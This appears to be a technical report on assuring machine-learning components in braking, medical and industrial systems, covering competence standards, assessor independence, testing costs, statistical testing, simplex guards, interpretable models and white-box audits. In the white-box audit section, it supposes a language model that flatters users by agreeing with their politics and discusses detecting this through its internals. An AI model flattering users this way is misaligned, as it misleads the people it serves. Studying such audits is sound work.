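When separate teams build the model and the product, they can also leave the finished system untested. Many model developers considered their work done once they had delivered a model evaluated for accuracy, and several product teams had no plan to test the whole system, including the model. For automatic braking, a safety case built this way would have evidence that the pedestrian detector and the brakes each work, but no evidence that the car stops for pedestrians.

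*An Exploratory Study of V-Model in Building ML-Enabled Software* (2023) recommends separate documents for the system, its subsystems and its components. Each document should have an owner who approves it, a record of changes, and terms that every role understands. For the stop-sign detector, the document would have to state the 95% requirement along with the distance, the weather, the frame rate and exactly what counts as a miss.

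Separate teams need regular contact as well as good documents, because no document can cover every question. Nahar and colleagues found that developers usually had to understand the entire product before they could work out what the model needed to do, and some bypassed the product team and asked the client directly. The two organisations that developed the product and the model in parallel reported fewer problems, because their data scientists could reject unrealistic requirements early. Evidence from only two organisations is weak, but the explanation is convincing.

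### What the rules require of staff and assessors

IEC 61508-1, the part of the functional safety standard that covers management, requires an organisation to ensure that everyone responsible for safety work has suitable training, technical knowledge, experience and qualifications, and to document this competence. The competence criteria must be stricter when a failure would have worse consequences, the safety integrity level is higher, or the design or method is newer. A neural network examined with explanation methods is new in both design and method, which is a strong reason to involve specialists. But the standard doesn't prescribe a degree, a number of training hours or an examination in machine learning.

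The IET says these basic competence requirements still apply when a project uses AI, and that they include understanding the technology's limitations and being able to justify the safety argument. Under this reading, neither a data scientist with no safety training nor a safety engineer with no knowledge of AI would meet the requirements alone.

IEC 61508-1 also requires competent assessors and specifies how independent they must be. At safety integrity level (SIL) 1, an independent person is enough. SIL 2 requires an independent person or department, SIL 3 an independent department or organisation, and SIL 4 an independent organisation. New technology, a complex design or little experience with similar designs favours the more independent option. Replacing a conventional SIL 2 controller with a neural network could therefore make the assessment more expensive even if the SIL stayed the same.

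ISO 26262-2, the management part of the car standard, requires companies to ensure that people have the skills, competence and qualifications their responsibilities demand, and suggests a training programme as one way to do this. At the most demanding integrity level, the assessor must be independent of the responsible department in management, resources and release authority.

A company using ISO's PAS 8800 would have to show that its people are competent, because the specification tailors and extends ISO 26262, although none of its own clause headings concerns competence. Its staff would also have new work, including the safety analysis of datasets, the choice of metrics and thresholds, and the re-validation and re-approval of retrained models. The company could use this list of tasks to identify which skills it lacks.

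Notified bodies are the organisations that member states authorise to assess products under EU law. Article 31 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires them to have enough administrative, technical, legal and scientific staff permanently available, with knowledge of the relevant types of AI, data and computing. A notified body that subcontracts an assessment must still have enough expertise of its own to evaluate the subcontractor's work.

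The Act as adopted also lets a notified body request access to a trained model and its parameters if other reasonable ways of checking conformity have proved insufficient. This access allows white-box assessment, but is useful only to staff who can analyse a network. The Future of Life Institute, which publishes a guide to the Act, explains that third-party assessment applies to some biometric systems and to AI in products covered by certain EU laws. For medical AI, the assessors would also need medical-device expertise.

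NHS England's standards DCB0129, for manufacturers of health software, and DCB0160, for the organisations that use it, both require a clinical safety officer. The officer must be an experienced clinician with current professional registration and knowledge of risk management, but the standards don't require the officer to understand machine learning.

Gigiu (2025), in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, proposes that these officers use explanations as safety evidence in their existing documents. They would add a ranking of the most influential features to the hazard log, which lists known hazards and the measures against them, and use explanations of single cases to support verification. After release, they would also watch for changes in the explanations that might mean the model needs retraining.

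The proposal would avoid a new set of documents but make the officer's job harder. An officer who sees a near-zero score for ethnicity might record that the model ignores ethnicity, which the score does not establish. Gigiu illustrates the framework with a simulated sepsis warning system, so there is no evidence yet that officers could use the framework correctly in a hospital.

### How many qualified people are available

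The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market and estimates that they employ 12,500 people. These figures cover a broad field, including governance, law and bias auditing, so they do not show how many people could inspect the neural network in a braking system.

Assurance firms told the government that they struggled to find staff with the full range of skills. Research with the Alan Turing Institute found that firms relied on in-house training because outside courses had little practical value for auditors and relevant training was expensive. According to the roadmap, none of the existing certificates of competence in AI assurance were issued by an organisation accredited by UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body. Employers therefore cannot easily tell a good certificate from a poor one.

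Progress since then has been mostly organisational. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (June 2026) announced a consortium to develop a profession of AI assurance. The consortium, chaired by BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, has a year to produce a code of ethics and a skills framework. techUK, a trade association in the consortium, wrote that the sector still had no agreed competency framework and too few people with the right combination of skills.

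*How much technical talent is there?* (2026) searched for machine-learning researchers among about 3 million consultants and found a pool "in the low thousands", or roughly one in a thousand. The study describes this pool as substantial and as a way to expand technical AI assurance. These people could supply the machine-learning expertise in a mixed team. But the study selected them for research ability rather than safety experience, so probably far fewer could also do the safety work.

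Hiring more data scientists would not solve the problem alone. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research on fairness, privacy and related concerns, found more than 120 papers in which even the people assigned to this work often lacked the expertise for it. Several studies also reported that data scientists and engineers lacked training in presenting SHAP or LIME results to managers and compliance staff. The review does not focus on safety engineering, but the same problem arises there if a machine-learning engineer can calculate an explanation without being able to make its limits clear to the safety engineer.

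Administrative delays also make capacity among European assessors uncertain. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some member states are behind in appointing the authorities that must approve notified bodies for AI-enabled medical devices. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* also describes delays in designating national authorities. Assessors may have the skills, but they cannot do the work until an authority has approved their organisation.

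In Britain, UKAS is developing accreditation for bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. Auditors can use such a certification to check whether a company assigns responsibilities and reviews risks. They would need different skills to judge whether a deep network depends on the wrong sensor.

### What the work costs

The available figures cover only parts of the work and do not give a total cost. The table lists the main costs of white-box testing and explanation, with the closest figure for each from the studies and documents discussed so far.

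| Cost | Closest figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist staff | Low thousands of machine-learning researchers among 3 million consultants | Their pay and the number a project needs |
| Training | No price, although UK assurance firms report high costs | The length of the training and its effect |
| Inspecting explanations | 70 to 355 images per network with HUDD | The time per image and the safety analysis that follows |
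| Computing | About 830 hours on unfinished proofs for six image classifiers | The price of the machine and the proofs that finished |
| Independent assessment | Six months to a year for a cybersecurity certification | Any assessment of AI, and the assessor's fee |
| Repetition after retraining | No figure | The share of earlier evidence that remains valid |

The inspection figures assume five images for each group of errors that HUDD found, and the computing figure comes from the 2026 verification competition. The UK government took the certification time from a 2021 survey about the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products. Many firms in that survey had avoided the scheme because of its cost. Certification costs may therefore deter smaller companies, but the survey is little help in estimating the fee for assessing a neural network.

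Most of the expense may lie in choosing the properties to prove, working out what the errors mean for safety and defending the results to an assessor, rather than in computing and routine inspection. At an assumed $3 an hour, the 830 hours of machine time in the verification competition would cost about $2,500. If an engineer spent two minutes on each of 355 images, the inspection would take about 12 hours.

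Teams may struggle to estimate even their own costs. In Nahar and colleagues' study, 19 participants said the uncertainty of machine learning made it hard to predict how long a component would take to develop. Some teams allowed extra time for research at the start, while others released a weaker model when time ran out. A safety project cannot responsibly release a weaker model that misses its safety requirement.

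General estimates of the cost of complying with AI law would not fill these gaps, because they typically include legal advice, registration and record-keeping, much of which a company would need even without white-box testing. Nor would the value of the whole British assurance market, £1.01 billion in 2024, which includes services unrelated to white-box testing.

### Paying again after retraining

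Retraining can make a one-time expense recur. When a conventional program fails a test, a programmer can often correct the faulty line and repeat the tests. Jöckel and colleagues argue that engineers can't locate and fix individual faults in a trained model this way. If the model misses its target, the developers have to build a new one and collect new test data, because their knowledge of the old data could influence the new model.

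The amount of data can be large. The stop-sign calculation by Kläs and colleagues used 100,000 test images. If each image took ten seconds to label, one test set would take about 278 hours and three would take more than 800. A black-box project would need these labels too, so the labelling time is not strictly due to white-box work.

Explanations can, however, increase the number of images a team needs. Once engineers have used the failures grouped by HUDD to improve a network, those images no longer provide an independent test of it. The team needs a separate set that it keeps untouched for the final test.

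A simple formula shows how these expenses accumulate:

total cost = F + n × V

Suppose setting up the methods and the safety argument takes 400 hours, and analysing each version of the model takes another 100. One version then takes 500 hours in total, and ten versions take 1,400. Halving the setup time would save 200 hours in either case, whereas halving the analysis time would save 50 hours for one version and 500 for ten. A team that expects to retrain often therefore has more reason to automate its analyses, while a team with a frozen model gains more from reusing an existing safety argument.

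### Ways to lower the cost

Argument templates reduce F by giving a team the structure of a safety case in advance. The SMIRK team built a complete case with AMLAS's templates but did not compare it with one written without them, so the time saved is unknown. Templates also make it easy to put unsuitable evidence in a section, such as a heat map where proof of robustness belongs.

Shared training can spread the cost of a course over several companies. Participants in the interview study suggested sessions to agree on common terms, and the SMIRK team also called for training. A short session on what "false positive" means in a model test and on the road would cost little and could prevent a serious misreading. These recommendations come from experience, and neither study measured whether training reduced errors.

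*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (V. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of tools and processes for monitoring, documenting and controlling models in use. Some of these tools turn legal or safety requirements into rules that a computer can check, and block a new model if it misses a threshold or lacks a record of where its data came from. In the emergency-braking example, such a tool could vary the wiper signal in all 5,000 recorded situations each time the network changed.

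Many of the 44 studies proposed designs or prototypes, and fewer tested them in realistic use. The choice of studies was also somewhat subjective. Two reviewers separately decided which full papers to include, and their agreement score was only 0.28, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. They settled their differences by discussion. The review supports automation as a promising way to repeat known checks, but it does not give a figure for the hours a safety team would save.

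AI assistants could take over some of the less repetitive work, and the rapid development of the Vibecheck verifier shows that they can save an expert's time. *The Competence Shadow* gives a good reason to be more careful with safety analysis than with programming. A program can be tested, but a hazard analysis rarely has one correct answer that software can check. If an assistant leaves out the hazard of a car braking for no reason, the document may still look complete, and the project depends on a competent engineer to notice.

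## Alternatives to white-box testing and explanation

A safety team could try to avoid these problems by testing the model only from the outside, surrounding it with a simpler system, judging it by its results in use, or choosing a different model that people can read. All of these still require expertise, but some require much less knowledge of machine learning.

### Statistical black-box testing

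Black-box testing works the same way for any model and does not require the team to analyse the network. They only have to count dangerous failures on inputs from real use.

Suppose p is the highest acceptable probability of a dangerous failure on one use. A model that fails with probability p will pass n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this must be at most 0.05:

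(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, the team needs roughly 3/p tests without a failure. The table shows the numbers for the highest failure probability that each safety integrity level (SIL) permits for a rarely used function.

| SIL | Highest permitted failure probability | Tests needed with no failure | Tests needed with one failure |
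|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 29 | 46 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 299 | 473 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

Before testing starts, the team has to set the number of tests and the number of failures it will accept. If it sees a failure and keeps adding tests until the result looks good enough, its real confidence is below 95%.

At ten seconds per image, labelling 30,000 images takes about 83 hours, which is feasible for most safety projects. Collecting 30,000 independent cases that represent real use is much harder. Bensalem and colleagues define the probability of failure using the operational profile, which gives the probability that each input will occur in use. They sum these probabilities over all the inputs that the model gets wrong.

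A detector might miss 0.01% of pedestrians by day and 1% at night. If 1% of the test images show night scenes, the detector's failure probability in the test is about 0.0002. If the cars do 20% of their driving at night, the same detector's failure probability in use is about 0.0021, ten times higher. Someone who knows how people will use the cars has to supply the 20% figure, and a safety engineer has to define which misses are dangerous.

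### Miles without a death

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation started from the American rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have no higher a death rate, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

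This is the minimum, because it assumes nobody dies. To estimate a death rate of 1.09 to within 20%, the company would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles. To have an 80% chance of showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, it would need about 11 billion miles. Injuries are far more common, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match the human injury rate.

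Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies cannot establish safety just by driving. Ten years later, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, almost exactly the minimum distance Kalra and Paddock gave. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, puts the national death rate at 1.20 per 100 million miles in 2024. This slight rise lowers the minimum to about 250 million miles.

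Waymo's total still doesn't establish how its death rate compares with the national rate. The company counts deaths together with serious injuries, and according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, it has not yet driven enough miles to analyze them separately. A single death would raise the required distance from 250 million to about 395 million miles. The national rate also includes freeways, which Waymo leaves out of its comparison.

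The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo's figures imply about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by IIHS, the research institute of American car insurers, compared about 50 million driverless miles with 222 billion human miles. It found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police and 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

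These results give some reason to be less pessimistic than Kalra and Paddock, because large improvements are easier to detect. By their formula, showing a 50% reduction in deaths would take about 1.1 billion miles instead of 11 billion. But most companies have driven far less than that, and only Waymo publishes the mileage researchers need to calculate a crash rate.

Black-box evidence of this kind also takes more skill than counting crashes. The IIHS researchers removed hundreds of duplicate records and then judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of the 736 remaining crashes. Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo, report that an expansion in San Francisco moved one fleet's driving into busier areas, where the expected crash rate for human drivers was more than 30% above the county average. An analyst who used the county average would have judged the fleet too harshly.

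Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, objects in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) that overall figures can serve as publicity and obscure unusual failures. He is right that an average can hide such failures. Timing is an even bigger problem for a safety case, because the cars had to be on public roads before anyone could collect the data. Waymo treats its crash figures as a retrospective check and uses a separate safety case to decide whether its system is ready. The figures also combine several years of driving, so they may not describe any single version of the software.

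### A simpler guard around the model

Engineers can also accept that the model will sometimes be wrong and limit the harm it can do. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby argue for this in *Assurance of AI Systems from a Dependability Perspective* (2024). Conventional assurance requires an almost complete understanding of critical components, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. They therefore recommend trusting the learned component as little as possible and guarding it with simpler systems that engineers can assure by established methods.

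The most direct kind of guard is a safety envelope, such as a fixed maximum on the fuel flow that a model can set for a gas turbine. The simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, adds a simple, proven controller as a backup to the complex one that normally runs the system. A monitor checks whether the backup could still bring the system to safety, and switches to it if the next action might make recovery impossible.

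Suppose a learned controller drives a shuttle along a closed track towards a fixed barrier. The monitor checks the shuttle every T seconds. The learned controller can accelerate at no more than a, and the proven controller brakes at b. At speed v, the monitor must switch if the distance to the barrier is less than

d = vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)² / 2b

The first two terms are the distance the shuttle could travel before the next check, and the last is the braking distance from the speed it could have reached by then. At 10 m/s, with checks every half second, a = 1 m/s² and b = 2 m/s², the monitor must switch at about 33 metres.

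This calculation does not depend on how the learned controller works. Even if it produced random commands, the shuttle would still stop as long as the sensors, monitor and brakes worked as assumed. A control engineer can prove the formula, and an assessor can apply existing standards to the monitor and the proven controller. The safety argument needs almost no machine-learning expertise, less than any of the other alternatives.

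However, the guard may make the system less useful. If wet rails reduce the braking rate to 1 m/s², the switching distance rises to about 60 metres. For the guarantee to hold in the rain, engineers must either measure the condition of the rails or slow the shuttle early on dry days too.

The formula also needs the distance to the barrier, which a simple track sensor can measure. A monitor cannot rely on such a simple sensor to identify a pedestrian beside the road. Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules published in 2017, uses much the same calculation to set a safe following distance between cars. The calculation assumes that the car has correctly detected the vehicle in front, so it gives no protection if the detector misses that vehicle.

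Bloomfield and Rushby recognise this limit. Where a guard has to use machine learning to perceive its surroundings, they suggest using diverse detectors, several layers of defence, very narrow operating conditions and explanations to reduce the trust placed in it. A team that chose a guard to avoid explaining its network may therefore still have to explain the machine learning in the guard.

Diverse detectors help less if they make the same mistakes. If two detectors each miss 1% of pedestrians independently, both miss the same 0.01%. If the second detector also misses half the people the first one misses, the figure is 0.5%, fifty times as high. Safety engineers need test data from both detectors on the same pedestrians to know which figure is closer to the real rate.

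A guard can also create hazards. In SMIRK, a simulated emergency-braking system, the network that rejects unfamiliar images can stop the car from braking for a real person. Some functions, such as deciding when to take a patient off a ventilator, have no safe state to switch to. A guard therefore works well when simple measurements define the danger and the system can stop safely, but poorly when the system relies on the model to recognise the danger.

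### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for inherently interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argues that a post hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model on every input could replace the model. She concludes that developers should use an interpretable model for important decisions whenever one performs well enough.

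Rudin argues that readable models need not be less accurate, contrary to common belief. Real data are noisy, so many models often perform almost equally well, and some of them are likely to be simple. In one of her examples, a short list of rules predicted another arrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool that some American courts use to assess defendants. The rules predicted an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three.

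Her argument is strongest for tables of meaningful measurements, where several studies have found readable models as accurate as opaque ones. The ventilator study by Jia and colleagues is a partial exception. Its convolutional network clearly outperformed every readable model, but one readable model, the decision tree, did better than two of the opaque ones. A newer method for building readable models might have narrowed the gap.

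A readable model can reveal a danger that accuracy figures don't show. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a case from the 1990s in which researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A rule-based model indicated that asthma lowered the risk. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved lives, so the pattern was real but sending these patients home would have been disastrous.

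The researchers also had a more accurate neural network but decided against using it because it might have learned the same pattern, and others that nobody could see. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues presented a readable model for this task that was about as accurate as the opaque models they compared it with. It added up a separate curve for each measurement and a few combined effects, so a doctor could find the curve for asthma and correct it.

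This approach replaces skill in explanation methods with work by people who know the subject. A doctor has to choose meaningful measurements and check the rules, and a machine-learning engineer has to find a simple model that performs well. The model must also stay small enough to review. A decision tree with three levels of questions has at most 8 outcomes, which an assessor can check in an afternoon. A tree with 10 levels can have 1,024 outcomes, and one with 20 levels about a million, so a large tree can be as hard to review as a network.

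Images are the hardest case for readable rules. A 200-by-200-pixel camera image has 40,000 values, and no single pixel means "leg" or "wheelchair". If a pedestrian moves slightly to the left, nearly all the relevant values change, so a rule about particular pixels would be useless.

Rudin and colleagues have tried to extend readability to images with networks that compare parts of a new picture with stored parts of training pictures. For example, such a network might identify a bird because its beak resembles a stored one. A person can read this comparison, but the network still calculates the resemblance in layers that nobody can read. Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that barely noticeable image compression could change which parts such a network treated as similar. These networks are easier to examine than ordinary ones, but an assessor could not review one the way they would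 review a small decision tree.

### Validation in place of explanation

Some researchers prefer evidence that a model works to an explanation of how it works. In *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues discussed a heat map that highlighted much of one section of a lung in a chest X-ray from which a model had diagnosed pneumonia. A doctor could not tell whether the model had responded to signs of infection, the outline of the heart or some irrelevant texture, and would probably assume it had used the same features a doctor would. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thorough validation instead, including tests on patients from outside the hospital where the model was developed.

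Regulators already accept this reasoning for some drugs, which they approve on the results of trials although nobody fully understands how the drugs work. The comparison is good, but drug trials are expensive, and a model can change when its developer retrains it on new data, whereas a drug's composition stays the same.

Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025), in *Beyond Explainability*, extend the argument to regulation. They define validation as ensuring that a system's outputs are reliable, consistent and robust, and classify systems by whether they are valid and whether they are explainable. They would allow a valid but opaque system where explanation is too difficult or expensive. They would keep an explainable but not fully validated system out of high-stakes use, though developers could test it in a controlled setting. To support this, they propose validation before and after release,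 independent evaluators, shared public datasets and legal liability for failures.

The classification sets sensible priorities, since a clear explanation of a dangerous model doesn't make it safe. But a regulator can classify a system as "valid but opaque" only after someone has shown that it is valid, which is the difficult part. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel make a policy argument without experiments and give no figures for their claim that validation often costs less. They add that developers should still provide explanations at reasonable cost, and that researchers need to establish how far anyone can assess the validity of systems that change.

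Validation can miss mistakes like the one in the pneumonia case. In test records from the same hospitals, patients with asthma would also have received intensive care, so the model would predict their survival correctly and pass. Records from another hospital with the same practice would not reveal the mistake either. A trial in which hospitals acted on the model's predictions would reveal it, but only by putting patients in danger.

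However, the team could have found the problem without access to the model's internals, by changing "asthma" from yes to no in a few hundred records and comparing the outputs. They would still have needed a reason to suspect asthma, which in this case came from the readable rules.

### The case for access to the model

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors who can only submit inputs and read outputs will miss too much. These auditors can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, and they choose which to try based on their own ideas about what might go wrong. A developer who knows the tests can also adjust the model to pass them without correcting the underlying fault.

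With white-box access, auditors can use gradients to search for failures, alter the model's internal activity, and retrain it slightly to see whether a harmful ability reappears. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to the training data, code, documentation and results of the developer's own tests. This access reveals problems, and it saves time because developers may have spent weeks or months finding settings that an auditor would otherwise have to rediscover.

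Casper and colleagues' central claim, that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions, needs some qualification. The failure-free formula gives a guarantee at a stated level of confidence, and a team can investigate its assumptions that the tests are independent and represent real use. But the guarantee covers only the average probability of failure, whereas Casper and colleagues are mainly concerned with the worst case.

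The difference matters when a failure is very rare in ordinary use. Suppose a detector fails to detect anyone wearing a certain printed pattern, which appears in one encounter in ten million. A random test of 30,000 encounters has about a 0.3% chance of including it. The detector would almost certainly pass, and the test would be right about its average performance. If a popular clothing brand then adopted the pattern, many people would be at risk. A gradient-based search has a better chance of finding this weakness in advance because it doesn't depend on the pattern appearing in a random sample.

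White-box access does not prove that failures are absent either. Casper and colleagues give the example of a language model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. If a classifier cannot predict from the model's internal activity whether a user is liberal or conservative, they consider this stronger evidence against such flattery than examples of good answers. But the classifier might fail because it is too weak, and even if it succeeded, that would not show that the model used the information.

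Casper and colleagues concede that methods for interpreting a model's internals are imperfect and that thorough analysis of large models is still an unsolved problem. They also acknowledge that some black-box attacks on language models, including prompts written by people, work as well as white-box ones. Much of their evidence comes from language models and image classifiers, so it doesn't show how much a white-box audit would improve the safety case for a car or a medical device.

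Developers also worry that auditors given access to their models will leak them. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their tools through a remote interface without copying the model, or having them work at the developer's premises under confidentiality rules like those in financial auditing. They point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to nuclear sites. These arrangements can reduce the risk of leaks, but auditors still need machine-learning expertise, which is in short supply.

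Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel object to relying on explanations, while Casper and colleagues defend access to a model's internals. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because an auditor can use that access without producing any explanation. For instance, gradients can help choose the inputs for a validation test. Validation should come first because it measures what a model does, but for a high-risk function, Casper and colleagues have the better argument about whether auditors should be able to inspect the internals.

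### A pump and a pedestrian

Suppose a factory uses a network to predict from vibration readings when a pump's bearing will fail. A missed warning could let the bearing overheat, but a conventional temperature switch then stops the pump before anyone is in danger. The risk is much higher for a network that detects pedestrians for automatic emergency braking.

| Approach | Pump bearing | Pedestrian braking |
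|---|---|---|
| Black-box testing | 29 bearing failures, all predicted, would support a failure probability below 0.1 | About 30,000 independent encounters would support a probability below 0.0001 |
| Simpler guard | The temperature switch protects people without the network | The guard also has to recognise pedestrians, or brake for harmless objects |
| Readable model | A small tree could use a few vibration measurements | Single pixels have no meaning that a person could check |
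| Validation in use | Maintenance records reveal missed warnings at little cost | Missed pedestrians may come to light through injuries |
| White-box evidence | Could help repair the model, but adds little to the safety case | Can reveal some dangerous misses before release |

White-box analysis would be hard to justify as a safety expense for the pump. The switch protects people even if the network fails completely, and an engineer who already maintains such equipment can specify and test the switch.

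Emergency braking is different because each of the less demanding approaches leaves a serious gap. A test of 30,000 encounters without a miss is compatible with a failure probability of almost 0.0001. If the whole fleet met a million pedestrians a year in situations that required braking, it could miss up to about 100 of them, and the test would not show which ones.

A gradient-based search might show that the detector misses people whose coats are almost the same brightness as the wall behind them. A vehicle engineer can then judge whether this happens on real roads and stage the scene with an actual coat, wall and camera. If the detector still misses the person, the team has found a repeatable defect before the car goes on sale, and can retrain the network or add a sensor that doesn't depend on brightness. The search cannot replace the 30,000 encounters, because it selects for difficult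 images and so can't be used to estimate how often the car will fail.
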